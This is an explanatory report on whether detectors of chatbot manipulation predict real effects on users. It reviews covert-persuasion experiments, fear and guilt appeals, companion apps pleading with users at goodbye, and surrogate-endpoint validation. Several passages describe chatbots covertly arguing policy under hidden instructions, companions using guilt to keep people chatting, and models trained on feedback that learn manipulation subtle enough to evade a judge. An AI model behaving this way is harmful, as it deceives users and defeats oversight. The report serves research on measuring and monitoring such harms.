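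One of the researchers' additional classifiers looked for replies that ignored a user's discomfort or need for space. It flagged 14.2% of messages from the engaging voice and 3.2% of those in text, yet dependence was lower with the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that voice conversations may score badly because the chatbot sometimes cuts people off before they finish a thought. Three versions of the chatbot are too few to establish a correlation between flagged messages and dependence, but the example shows how a classifier can flag replies because of the medium rather than the way the chatbot treats people.

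### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot platform with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three US states. After people had used it for at least four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

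- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people):** for eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.
- **No persuasion (1,106 people):** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Overt persuasion (632 people):** people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

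The hidden instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week but let them choose the topics.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. The comparison remained fair, but the changes probably made exposure more common than it would be in ordinary use. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the covert group.

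Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95% interval about 0 to 0.07), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. The covert figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the 40% who never encountered the subject. Dividing by the share who did gives a rough effect per exposed person:

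0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on the other 40%. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a chatbot told to oppose basic income also described other welfare programmes more critically. Some of the 0.034 would then come from people counted as unexposed, and 0.06 would be too high. The calculation also assumes that people in the comparison groups didn't encounter the same arguments, and according to the logs, only about 1% of them did.

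Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people whose chatbot argued its assigned side. Among those who took the final survey, the instruction raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068. Both estimates average over people who saw one brief remark and people who saw several.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion. If exposed people had moved as much as people in the overt conversation, the whole covert group would have moved by 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.22 standard deviations, about six times the actual effect.

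One likely reason is that the covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to strengthen the effect. The third of the covert group whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest openings, but showed no larger effect.

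Time may be another reason. People in the overt group answered the questions immediately after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the data, so this is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

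Another test on the same platform provides better evidence about whether effects fade. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave both sides. They paid people to discuss the subject, so exposure was less of a problem. Attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations during the test and by 0.10 three weeks later. After nine weeks the difference was 0.03 and no longer significant. The researchers had also planned to measure attitudes to basic income again four weeks after the final survey, but they cancelled this because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the overt effect lasted.

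The covert group was more likely than the group without persuasion to say the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). But they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so their stated willingness to keep using the platform was a poor guide to how much they used it.

The experiment didn't test a manipulation detector, and many of the covert arguments may have contained no manipulative cue at all.

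### Why a flag can mean less, or more, in deployment

Suppose a detector flags any conversation in which a chatbot covertly argues for a policy. In a laboratory, where people spend the whole conversation on that policy, flagged users' opinions might shift by a third of a standard deviation. On a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built, the detector could also flag someone who asked about a tax form and read two sentences about basic income. A company that multiplied its number of flagged users by the laboratory effect would greatly overestimate how many minds its chatbot had changed.

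A study like this would also need to estimate how many users will encounter the manipulation. Before their experiment, Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue for or against basic income, using real opening messages from participants. The chatbot raised basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it. In live use, it did so in about 3.4%. One possible reason for the difference is that the participants in the earlier test had been doing assigned tasks, such as researching economic data.

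A detector's flags are also less reliable when the cue is rare. Suppose a detector flags 94% of the conversations that contain a cue and 2% of those that don't, and the cue adds 5 points to a user's belief shift wherever it appears.

| | Laboratory | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversations that contain the cue** | 30% | 1% |
| **Flagged conversations that really contain it** | 95% | 32% |
| **Extra shift in flagged conversations** | 4.6 points | 1.6 points |

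The flag predicts much less in deployment because two thirds of the flags there are false alarms, even though the detector and the effect of the cue have not changed.

Flag rates can also differ because the users differ. On the live platform, voice conversations triggered most of Phang and colleagues' classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the text chatbot produced the most emotional cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. An analyst with only the platform data might have wrongly attributed the difference to voice itself.

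A flagged message can also affect users more in deployment than in an experiment. A lonely person who has confided in a companion app for a year may react more strongly to "please don't leave" than a paid participant who started using the chatbot 15 minutes earlier.

### Designing a longer study

Suppose the maker of a companion app wants to know whether a detector's flags for guilt appeals track users' emotional dependence. Its chatbot already makes these appeals when users say goodbye. With users' consent, the company could remove the appeals for eight weeks for a randomly chosen half of users.

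| When | What the company records |
|---|---|
| **Two weeks and one week before** | Emotional dependence, loneliness, usual time on the app and reasons for using it |
| **Weeks 1 to 8** | Every goodbye, every flag and time spent, with a short dependence survey each week |
| **End of week 8** | The full questionnaire |
| **Four weeks later** | The full questionnaire again, after a month in which nobody received the appeals |

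Two baseline surveys are better than one because they reduce regression to the mean. The company should randomise users rather than individual conversations, since a guilt appeal in one conversation can still affect the user the next day.

The study should run the detector on both groups to check that guilt appeals became rarer, and it should also count goodbyes. The number of flags per goodbye measures how the chatbot behaves, but a user's exposure depends on the number per week. Someone who opens the app ten times a day could have a low rate of flags per goodbye and still receive more guilt appeals than anyone else.

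Low exposure greatly increases the number of participants a study needs. If only 60% of users receive an appeal, the average effect on the whole group is 60% of the effect on those who do. Detecting it takes 1 / 0.6² = 2.8 times as many people as it would if everyone received one. If a third receive one, it takes nine times as many.

Dropout can hide harm when the people who were harmed leave the study. Suppose that 100 people who receive the appeals would have an average dependence score of 2 without them. The appeals raise the scores of 20 people to 4, so the average becomes 2.4. If ten of those 20 delete the app and stop answering surveys, the average among the remaining 90 is 2.2, and the measured effect shrinks by about half. This could happen even if dropout were equal in the two groups, because ten people in the group that doesn't receive the appeals might leave because they are bored.

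The company should therefore keep surveying people after they leave the app and analyse everyone as part of the group they were assigned to. Velez and colleagues got final answers from 81% of people in each group, and checked that those who answered had similar backgrounds and earlier views across groups. A company could also calculate how bad the missing people's scores would have to be to change its conclusion.

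Reverse causation is the other main problem. A man who has just had a break-up may open the app more often, say goodbye more often and so receive more guilt appeals. The flags on his chats and his dependence on the app would rise together even if the appeals had no effect. Weekly surveys help a little, because the company can check whether flags in one week predict a change in dependence by the next, and whether dependence predicts later flags. But the break-up could cause both, whichever appears first.

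Random assignment allows a better check. Suppose removing the guilt appeals cuts the average number of flagged replies over eight weeks from 12 to 2 and lowers dependence by 0.10 points. That is 0.01 points per flagged reply, assuming the removal affects dependence only through those replies and each one adds the same amount. Suppose also that among people who still receive the appeals, each additional flagged reply is associated with 0.04 points more dependence. About three quarters of that association would then probably come from differences between users. The flags could still help the company find its most dependent users, but removing the appeals would lower their dependence much less than the company would expect from the correlation.

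## Finding out why a correlation is weak, absent or reversed

Suppose a team runs the fear-appeal study planned earlier and finds a partial correlation of −0.08 (95% interval −0.14 to −0.02) between the rate of fear appeals and movement towards the chatbot's sales goal. Another team studies guilt appeals in the same way and finds a partial correlation of 0.02. Neither result shows on its own that the appeals have no influence or that the detector is useless. Each team should work through the possible explanations, starting with those it can check with data it already has. Several can be true at once, so finding one doesn't rule out the rest.

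### Noisy labels or outcomes

Random errors pull a correlation towards zero but don't reverse it, so they can't explain the −0.08. They could explain the 0.02, but only if they were very large. For a true correlation of 0.30 to shrink to 0.02, the reliabilities of the score and the outcome would have to multiply to (0.02 / 0.30)² = 0.004, or about 0.07 each if they are equal. If the team has measured both reliabilities at 0.5, the true correlation is probably nearer 0.04, and better labels won't help much.

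Reliability can be that low when a detector is used on unfamiliar text, as in the pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. The team can check whether the detector's errors are the problem by having people label a random sample of conversations and correlating their labels with the outcome. If they are, this correlation should be clearly higher than the detector's. With 300 conversations the margin of error is about ±0.11, so only a large rise would be convincing.

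To check the outcome measure, the team needs a treatment known to change beliefs. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved views of basic income by about a third of a standard deviation. If a similar conversation doesn't move the team's belief ratings, the problem is probably with the ratings.

### Too little variation in cues

A cue that almost everyone or almost no one receives can't have a strong correlation with anything, even if the labels are perfect. If a fear appeal adds 5 points to a belief shift with a standard deviation of 22, the correlation is 0.11 when half of users receive the appeal, but only 0.03 when 2% or 98% do.

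In these cases the difference between flagged and unflagged users is still 5 points, but its confidence interval is very wide. The team should therefore check how many users received each number of cues. Sometimes a different score varies more between users. Nearly every reply in the simulations by Poungpeth and colleagues contained a persuasive technique, so a score for "any technique" would have been the same for everyone, but counts of each technique might have differed. If the cue is rare, the team needs a new study in which about half of users receive it.

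### Resistant users and provoked users

A negative correlation can arise because a chatbot aims its appeals at people who are already resisting, or because the appeals provoke resistance. In the second case, which psychologists call reactance, people who feel pressured get angry and try to reassert their freedom.

The timing of users' objections can help tell these apart. The table gives invented figures for the share of users who object just before and just after the first guilt appeal, or the same point in the conversation for users who never received one.

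| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Appeals aimed at resistant users:** received one | 40% | 40% |
| Did not receive one | 15% | 15% |
| **Appeals that provoke resistance:** received one | 15% | 40% |
| Did not receive one | 15% | 15% |

In both cases, 40% of the users who received an appeal end up arguing, compared with 15% of the others. An analyst who looked only at the end of the conversation couldn't tell the cases apart. But a user can't react to an appeal she hasn't read, so any difference between the groups before the appeal must have another cause.

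This check misses people who resist silently. The decisive test is to include or omit the appeal at random at a fixed point in the conversation. If the chatbot had been using the appeal mostly on users who were already resistant, the negative relation will disappear or become positive. If the appeal itself provokes resistance, people who get it will still move less towards the chatbot's goal than people who don't.

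### Whether fear and guilt appeals backfire

Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated negatively with belief change, but they didn't assign those appeals at random. Psychologists have run randomised experiments on similar messages for decades, mostly with fixed texts, pictures or videos rather than conversations.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, people who saw a more frightening message moved towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations more than the comparison group (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35). The researchers tested many kinds of message, behaviour and audience, and found none for which fear appeals significantly backfired. Highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

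The paper's figures imply that the true effects vary widely around the average, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them are below zero. This variation may partly depend on whether the message assures people that they can take the recommended step or that it will work. The effect was 0.43 with such reassurance and 0.21 without it. *Threatening communication* (2013) combined six studies that measured behaviour, and found that a threat had an effect only when this kind of reassurance was strong. A chatbot that warns of financial ruin without offering a believable remedy may therefore have little effect.

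The evidence on guilt is weaker. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations. That average includes effects on how guilty people felt, so it doesn't measure persuasion alone. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) found that more intense appeals caused more guilt and more anger, but the amount of guilt they caused was unrelated to how much they changed attitudes and intentions. According to Washington State University's summary of the research by Peng and colleagues, *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, guilt can backfire when a message explicitly blames someone for another's suffering.

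AI companions can provoke the same anger. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply to their farewell. People objected in 33% of the conversations where the companion described grabbing the user's arm, 21% of those where it said "I need you", and 4% of those where it said it had one more thing to say. Yet the arm-grabbing reply kept people in the chat about four times as long as a friendly goodbye. A tactic that provokes resistance could therefore correlate positively with time spent and negatively with belief change.

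This research makes a general backfire from fear appeals seem unlikely. The negative correlation seen with AI more likely reflects who received the appeals or what else the chatbot wrote. Reactance is a more serious possibility for guilt appeals. In the randomised groups of the Google DeepMind study, explicit steering added cues without making the chatbot less persuasive about public policy. This is some evidence against a large backfire from either fear or guilt, although other cues could have offset one.

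The older experiments may also be a poor guide to chatbots. Many concerned real dangers, such as smoking. In the Google DeepMind study, however, a message counts as a fear appeal only if it exaggerates or invents the danger. A user who spots the exaggeration can challenge it, and the chatbot may then make things worse by repeating it.

### Opposite effects in different users

An appeal can have a strong effect on individuals and none on average. Imagine a fear appeal that moves half of users 10 points towards the chatbot's goal and the other half 10 points away. The average effect is zero, but people's belief shifts become more spread out. If their standard deviation is 22 points without the appeal, it becomes:

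√(22² + 10²) = 24.2 points

This assumes that the appeal's effect on a person is unrelated to how far that person would have moved without it. A team that randomises the appeal can look for the extra spread, but it would need about 1,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the team already knew which trait divided the two halves, such as how much people worry about money, it could compare the effects in each half and would need only about 150 people. It therefore helps to think of likely traits before the study and measure them before the chat.

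Searching for traits that explain a weak or reversed correlation is risky once the results are known. In one experiment listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues, a fear appeal raised safe intentions by 1.06 standard deviations among men whose self-esteem depended little on their driving, and by 0.08 among men whose self-esteem depended on it heavily. In a second experiment, which included a measure of behaviour, the order reversed, with effects of −0.76 and 0.20 respectively. Each group had only 27 or 28 men, so at least one of these patterns could easily be chance. A team that finds opposite effects in two groups should test them again on new people before reporting that some users are immune.

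### Influence that the detector doesn't score

A chatbot may also change minds through something that isn't on the detector's list. The best evidence for this comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a study of 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions.

The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible. Others added a strategy, such as telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, or drawing out the user's views before arguing. The most successful prompt, which told the model to present facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the user's views both did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

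Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density as the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot made in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight prompts, information density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, although the interval was very wide (0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

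Hackenburg and colleagues found that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for release. They calculated these percentages by comparing a prediction based on information density with the best prediction they could make from everything they had randomised. The percentages therefore describe differences between kinds of chatbot, not why one user's views changed more than another's. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, so chatbots that made more claims may have been more persuasive partly because they wrote more or seemed more expert.

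Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. With the information prompt, however, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With the other prompts, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The information prompt therefore raised the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about two to more than nine.

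The evidence suggests that this chatbot's false claims were mostly a by-product rather than the reason it was persuasive. A detector of false claims would have given it a high score, and an analyst might have drawn the wrong conclusion from that. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

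A cue that increases belief shift can also appear to reduce it if the cue replaces information. Suppose a guilt appeal adds 1 point to a user's belief shift but replaces five factual claims worth 0.3 points each. Users who get the appeal will then move half a point less than users who get the claims. This could explain some of the negative correlations in the Google DeepMind study without reactance. To check, a team could randomise the guilt appeal while keeping the facts in the message the same.

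To look for influence that the detector doesn't score, a team can first compare the arms of its experiment. If a hidden goal has a large effect, but chatbots with that goal are equally effective whether or not they are told to use the listed cues, something other than those cues is probably responsible. Sabour and colleagues found this pattern when they added a list of tactics to a hidden goal. The team can then score other features of the text, such as the number of claims, the facts left out and the order in which options appear. It should randomise the most promising feature, since that feature may also correlate with the effect without causing it.

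If chatbots mislead people by omitting facts, the detector should look for omissions, and it may need the product details to find them. If they persuade people with accurate and relevant facts, the manipulation score should not count those facts, even if counting them would raise the correlation. The team should instead include the number of claims in its baseline.

### What the published studies have excluded

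The randomised comparison in the Google DeepMind study excludes some explanations for why the two chatbots had similar results in public policy. It doesn't depend on labels for individual conversations, so noisy labels can't explain the similarity. Too little variation in cues is also an unlikely explanation, because the two chatbots' cue rates were so different. Random assignment rules out one group having been more resistant to begin with. Provoked resistance, opposite effects and differences in information all remain possible, as does a modest effect that the study was too small to detect.

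The study's correlations for individual cues rule out much less. Akbulut and colleagues reported them only for cues with more than 150 observations, which avoids the worst problems with sparse data but leaves the rarest cues untested. Those correlations, and the negative one that Moore and colleagues found for appeals to authority, don't show whether appeals provoke resistance or are aimed at users who are already resistant.

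The near-zero correlations found by Shen and colleagues rule out very few explanations, because the researchers didn't report how often each detector flagged a conversation or how accurate it was on these chats. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues rules out the explanation that the appeals were aimed at resistant users. It also shows that some tactics provoke anger, but it measured time spent and messages sent rather than beliefs.

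Evidence on opposite effects on different people is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising the chatbot added only about 0.4 points to its average effect, which they take as a sign that people respond to political messages in similar ways. But the personalisation may have failed to match arguments to people, and the result isn't specific to fear or guilt. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, belief shifts varied about as much with a hidden incentive as without one, but a rough calculation suggests that this comparison could have missed opposite effects of up to 10 points.

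No published study appears to have randomised whether an AI uses a fear or guilt appeal in a persuasive conversation while keeping the facts it presents the same. Such an experiment could test whether these appeals provoke resistance, without confusing that effect with users' existing resistance or with missing information. With enough participants, it could also test whether the appeals persuade some users and put off others.

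| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Decisive check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noisy labels or outcomes** | Correlations shrink towards zero but keep their sign | Use careful human labels, and test the outcome with a treatment known to work | Improve the labels or average several questions |
| **Too little variation in cues** | Nearly all or nearly no users are flagged, and the difference in points is uncertain | Count how many users received each amount of the cue | Change the score, or give the cue to a random half of users |
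| **Tactics aimed at resistant users** | Users push back before the cue appears | Randomise the cue: the negative relation disappears or turns positive | Use the randomised estimate |
| **Tactics that provoke resistance** | Pushback and anger rise after the cue | Randomise the cue: people who get it move less towards the goal | Report the negative effect and test other outcomes, such as time spent |
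| **Opposite effects in different users** | The average effect is near zero, but outcomes are more spread out | Randomise the cue and compare effects across a trait chosen in advance | Report effects by group after confirming them on new people |
| **Influence the detector doesn't score** | The hidden goal works equally well with or without the listed cues | Randomise the suspected feature and hold the cues constant | Add misleading features to the detector and ordinary information to the baseline |

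## What a detector must show before its score stands in for an effect

Suppose a company finds that its detector's flags correlate with bad choices by users. Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so the company would like to run only the detector on its next model and take a lower score as evidence that the model does less harm. The score would be a surrogate, an easily obtained measure used in place of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, such as judging a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Their experience shows that a correlation between a surrogate and an outcome isn't enough to justify substituting one for the other.

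### How medicine tests a surrogate

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal criteria in 1989. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, a study of a throat cancer, applies them as four checks. For a chatbot, the treatment could be a new sales instruction, the surrogate could be whether the detector flags a conversation, and the outcome could be whether a customer buys a useless warranty. The checks would then be:

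- The instruction changes how many customers buy the warranty.
- The instruction changes how many conversations the detector flags.
- Customers with flagged conversations are more likely to buy.
- Flags capture the instruction's whole effect, so it makes no further difference among customers with the same flag result.

Suppose that without the instruction, 10% of customers buy a warranty after an unflagged conversation and 30% after a flagged one. The final check succeeds if these percentages stay the same with the instruction. In that case, the instruction increases sales only by producing more flagged conversations. If 20% now buy after an unflagged conversation, the instruction probably also increases sales in a way the detector misses, such as through conversations that leave out the manufacturer's guarantee.

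Few surrogates pass this check. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard", and most changes to a chatbot surely affect users in more than one way. Meeting the standard is also hard to verify, because researchers must show that no effect remains once they account for the surrogate. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually lacks the statistical power to show this. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline for clinical trials, considers Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

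Researchers therefore turned to comparing many trials, as Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. They then check how well one predicts the other:

effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on surrogate + error

For a perfect surrogate, *a* is zero, *b* is nonzero, and there is no error. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that this equation explains. This R² can be low even when patients with better surrogate values live longer, so British guidance warns against relying on correlations among patients alone.

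Surrogates fail for several reasons, which Weir and Taylor illustrate with drugs that improved a surrogate but increased deaths. A surrogate may accompany the outcome without causing it. For example, a detector's flags and users' bad choices might both be more common in long conversations. A surrogate may also cover only one of several causes of the outcome, as when a detector misses manipulation by omission. Finally, a treatment can have harmful side effects unrelated to the surrogate. Training a companion app not to plead with users, for instance, might make it colder towards people in distress.

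Surrogate outcomes in medicine aren't always validated before they are used. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug authorisations based on surrogates. The review found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of them, and a consistently high correlation for only 5%. Another review found that trials using surrogates reported effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials measuring outcomes that mattered to patients. A company that reports only a fall in manipulation flags could similarly overstate its progress.

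### Eight versions of a shopping chatbot

To apply this method to a detector, a team needs several randomised comparisons in which the chatbot varies. The table below shows invented results for eight versions, each compared with the same reference chatbot. The outcome is the share of customers who choose the worse of two warranties.

| Version | Change in flagged replies (percentage points) | Change in bad choices (percentage points) |
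|---|---|---|
| **A** | −4 | −1 |
| **B** | −2 | +1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | +3 | +2 |
| **E** | +6 | +1 |
| **F** | +10 | +4 |
| **G** | +15 | +3 |
| **H** | +20 | +6 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.91 (R² = 0.84), but with only eight versions, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98. Germany's health-technology institute, IQWiG, treats a surrogate's validation as highly reliable only if the lower end of that interval is at least 0.85. With the same correlation, the team would need about 46 versions to meet this standard. It could count different system prompts as versions, but 46 slight variations on one prompt would provide little evidence about a new model.

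The team can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest change in the surrogate that reliably predicts some change in the outcome. Here, a new version would have to raise the rate of flagged replies by about 8 points before the 95% prediction interval excluded zero effect on bad choices. The company could learn very little about which version is safer from a difference of 2 or 3 points.

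If about 20% of customers choose badly and the team tests 1,000 people per version, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, larger than most of the effects. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 12,300 people per version. A company would probably begin with belief ratings, which need fewer people, but that would validate the detector only for beliefs.

### What happened when researchers judged messages by their persuasiveness

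People who run health campaigns have a similar problem. They often ask members of the target audience how persuasive each draft message seems, then broadcast the one with the highest rating. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that the higher-rated message was actually more persuasive in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. The 95% interval is roughly 50% to 66%, so the ratings might still be slightly useful.

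Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion because they compared people instead of messages. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* combined 40 correlations between how effective people considered a message and their attitudes. The average was 0.41 after correcting for measurement error, so people who rated a message highly tended to agree with it afterwards. But when O'Keefe compared messages in 35 studies, the average rank correlation between their ratings and their actual persuasiveness was −0.053, so messages with higher ratings did not tend to persuade more.

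Both results can be true. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find every anti-smoking advert convincing and then quit, while a committed smoker dismisses the same adverts and keeps smoking. Ratings would then correlate with quitting even if none of the adverts had any effect. Similarly, flags could identify which users of one chatbot are most likely to choose badly and still fail to identify which chatbot causes more bad choices.

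The precedent isn't exact, because the campaigns asked people for an overall impression, while most detectors look for particular tactics. Ratings of a defined tactic, such as false urgency, might predict effects on users better than overall impressions do, but that needs testing across chatbots.

### New models, tasks, countries and periods

A detector that predicts effects well for one set of chatbots may not do so elsewhere. Medical evaluators face the same limitation. In the framework that Weir and Taylor describe, the strongest level of evidence requires trials with the same disease, type of treatment and comparison treatment as the new use. For a detector, that would mean similar models, tasks and users, and the same kind of control group.

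*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested how far manipulative behaviour carries over between tasks. It ran six models from different developers through 13,590 scenarios in six environments and scored the results with fixed rules.

| Environment | Main measure |
|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | How often the model overstates how much it values a shared resource |
| **Debate** | How often it moves a panel of AI jurors towards a false claim |
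| **Village Commons** | How much it holds back from a common pool |
| **Sales** | Share of misleading or false answers about a product |
| **Committee** | How far it privately overrates a candidate it has a hidden link to |
| **Inbox Triage** | How often it hides emails on a topic that its prompt discourages |

The researchers ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five environments, using prompts that permitted manipulation. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of environments had negative correlations. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld almost all its tokens from the common pool in Village Commons but gave misleading or false answers only 19% of the time in Sales.

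Six models are too few to rule out modest agreement. If the rankings were unrelated, the average correlation would usually fall between about −0.28 and 0.28. The measures also capture quite different behaviour, since a model that keeps its tokens is selfish but hasn't necessarily misled anyone. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of measures rather than unstable tendencies in the models.

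The causes of manipulation also varied between settings. Instructions and penalties mattered most in Bargaining and Village Commons. In Debate, Sales and Committee, where models could distort the facts, the difficulty of the task mattered most. Zaman and colleagues predicted in advance that instructions would matter more than difficulty in Inbox Triage, and they did. In Sales, a seller with a defective product had more to gain from misleading the buyer, so a developer that tests its chatbot only on good products could record few flags and still release a chatbot that misleads people about bad ones.

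None of these scores came from a manipulation detector or measured an effect on people. But if manipulative behaviour changes this much between tasks, even a perfect detector may rank models differently in sales chats than in health advice.

Research on ordinary persuasion gives another reason for caution. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US political campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. Common theories about what makes an advert persuasive had limited power to predict the results, and that power varied with context. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story and whether to present only one side. The average differences in persuasiveness were small, and neither option was reliably more persuasive, even under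 conditions that were supposed to favour it.

Countries can differ too, as the Google DeepMind study found, and the relation between score and effect can change over time, because users may learn to ignore fake countdowns or the company that supplies the judge model may update it. Rewording the judge's prompt can also matter. Chen and colleagues found that models predicted less persuasion when asked to observe a conversation than when asked to play the person being persuaded.

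To check whether a relation holds in a new setting, a team can predict the effect there before measuring it. Based on the eight shopping chatbots, a version with 12 points more flagged replies should raise bad choices by about 3.5 points, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.8 to 6.1. If a health chatbot with the same increase in flags raises bad choices by 12 points, which is outside that interval, the team needs a new validation study for health.

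### Training a model against the detector

A detector can also become less valid when developers train models to avoid its flags. Suppose the company trains a ninth version of its shopping chatbot this way. Its rate of flagged replies is 6 points lower than the reference's, but it sells the worse warranty by leaving out facts, so the rate of bad choices rises by 7 points. Based on the first eight versions, the company would have expected a fall of about 1 point. Adding the ninth lowers the correlation between flags and bad choices from 0.91 to 0.36.

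Training a model to lower a detector's score can remove the tactics the detector looks for and favour others. The detector may still label every message correctly, but the relation between its labels and the effect on users has changed. This is an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

Choosing the version with the fewest flags is less risky than training, but it can still reduce harm by less than the score suggests. If a company has 20 candidates, the lowest score will be about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. If the correlation between score and harm is 0.5 across candidates, the chosen version's expected harm will be only about 0.9 standard deviations below the average, or about half the improvement in the score.

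*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that training can produce manipulation a judge misses. The researchers trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation. Using a language-model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. Standard tests often found little or no increase in flattery or toxic language.

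More recent work has found similar problems with other judges. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model trained to produce moral arguments that an automated judge preferred. The model learned to sound more decisive rather than to judge better. Its answers also grew longer even though a penalty had removed the reward for length, apparently because the decisive style took more words. Blocking one known shortcut may therefore not be enough.

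Developers who only adjust prompts have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that researchers studying automatic prompt-writing largely trust the judge's score and optimise for it directly. It also cites earlier experiments in which a model's score kept rising while the quality of its answers fell.

None of these studies trained a chatbot against a manipulation detector and then measured the effect on real people, so it is unclear how quickly a detector's validity would decay. A developer can look for signs of decay by keeping a second detector out of training and having people read random samples of unflagged conversations. If the second detector's flags fall much less than the first's, the chatbot has probably learned to avoid the first detector's definitions. But both detectors might miss the same omissions, so the developer still needs to repeat its experiments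 with people after training.

### How Google uses efficacy and propensity

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which guides decisions about releasing its most capable models, treats effects on people as the main evidence about severe manipulation. Version 3.1, published in April 2026 and described in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), sets a critical level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Google measures this against a baseline without generative AI and still calls the level exploratory. It also uses a lower alert threshold to identify models that may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future.

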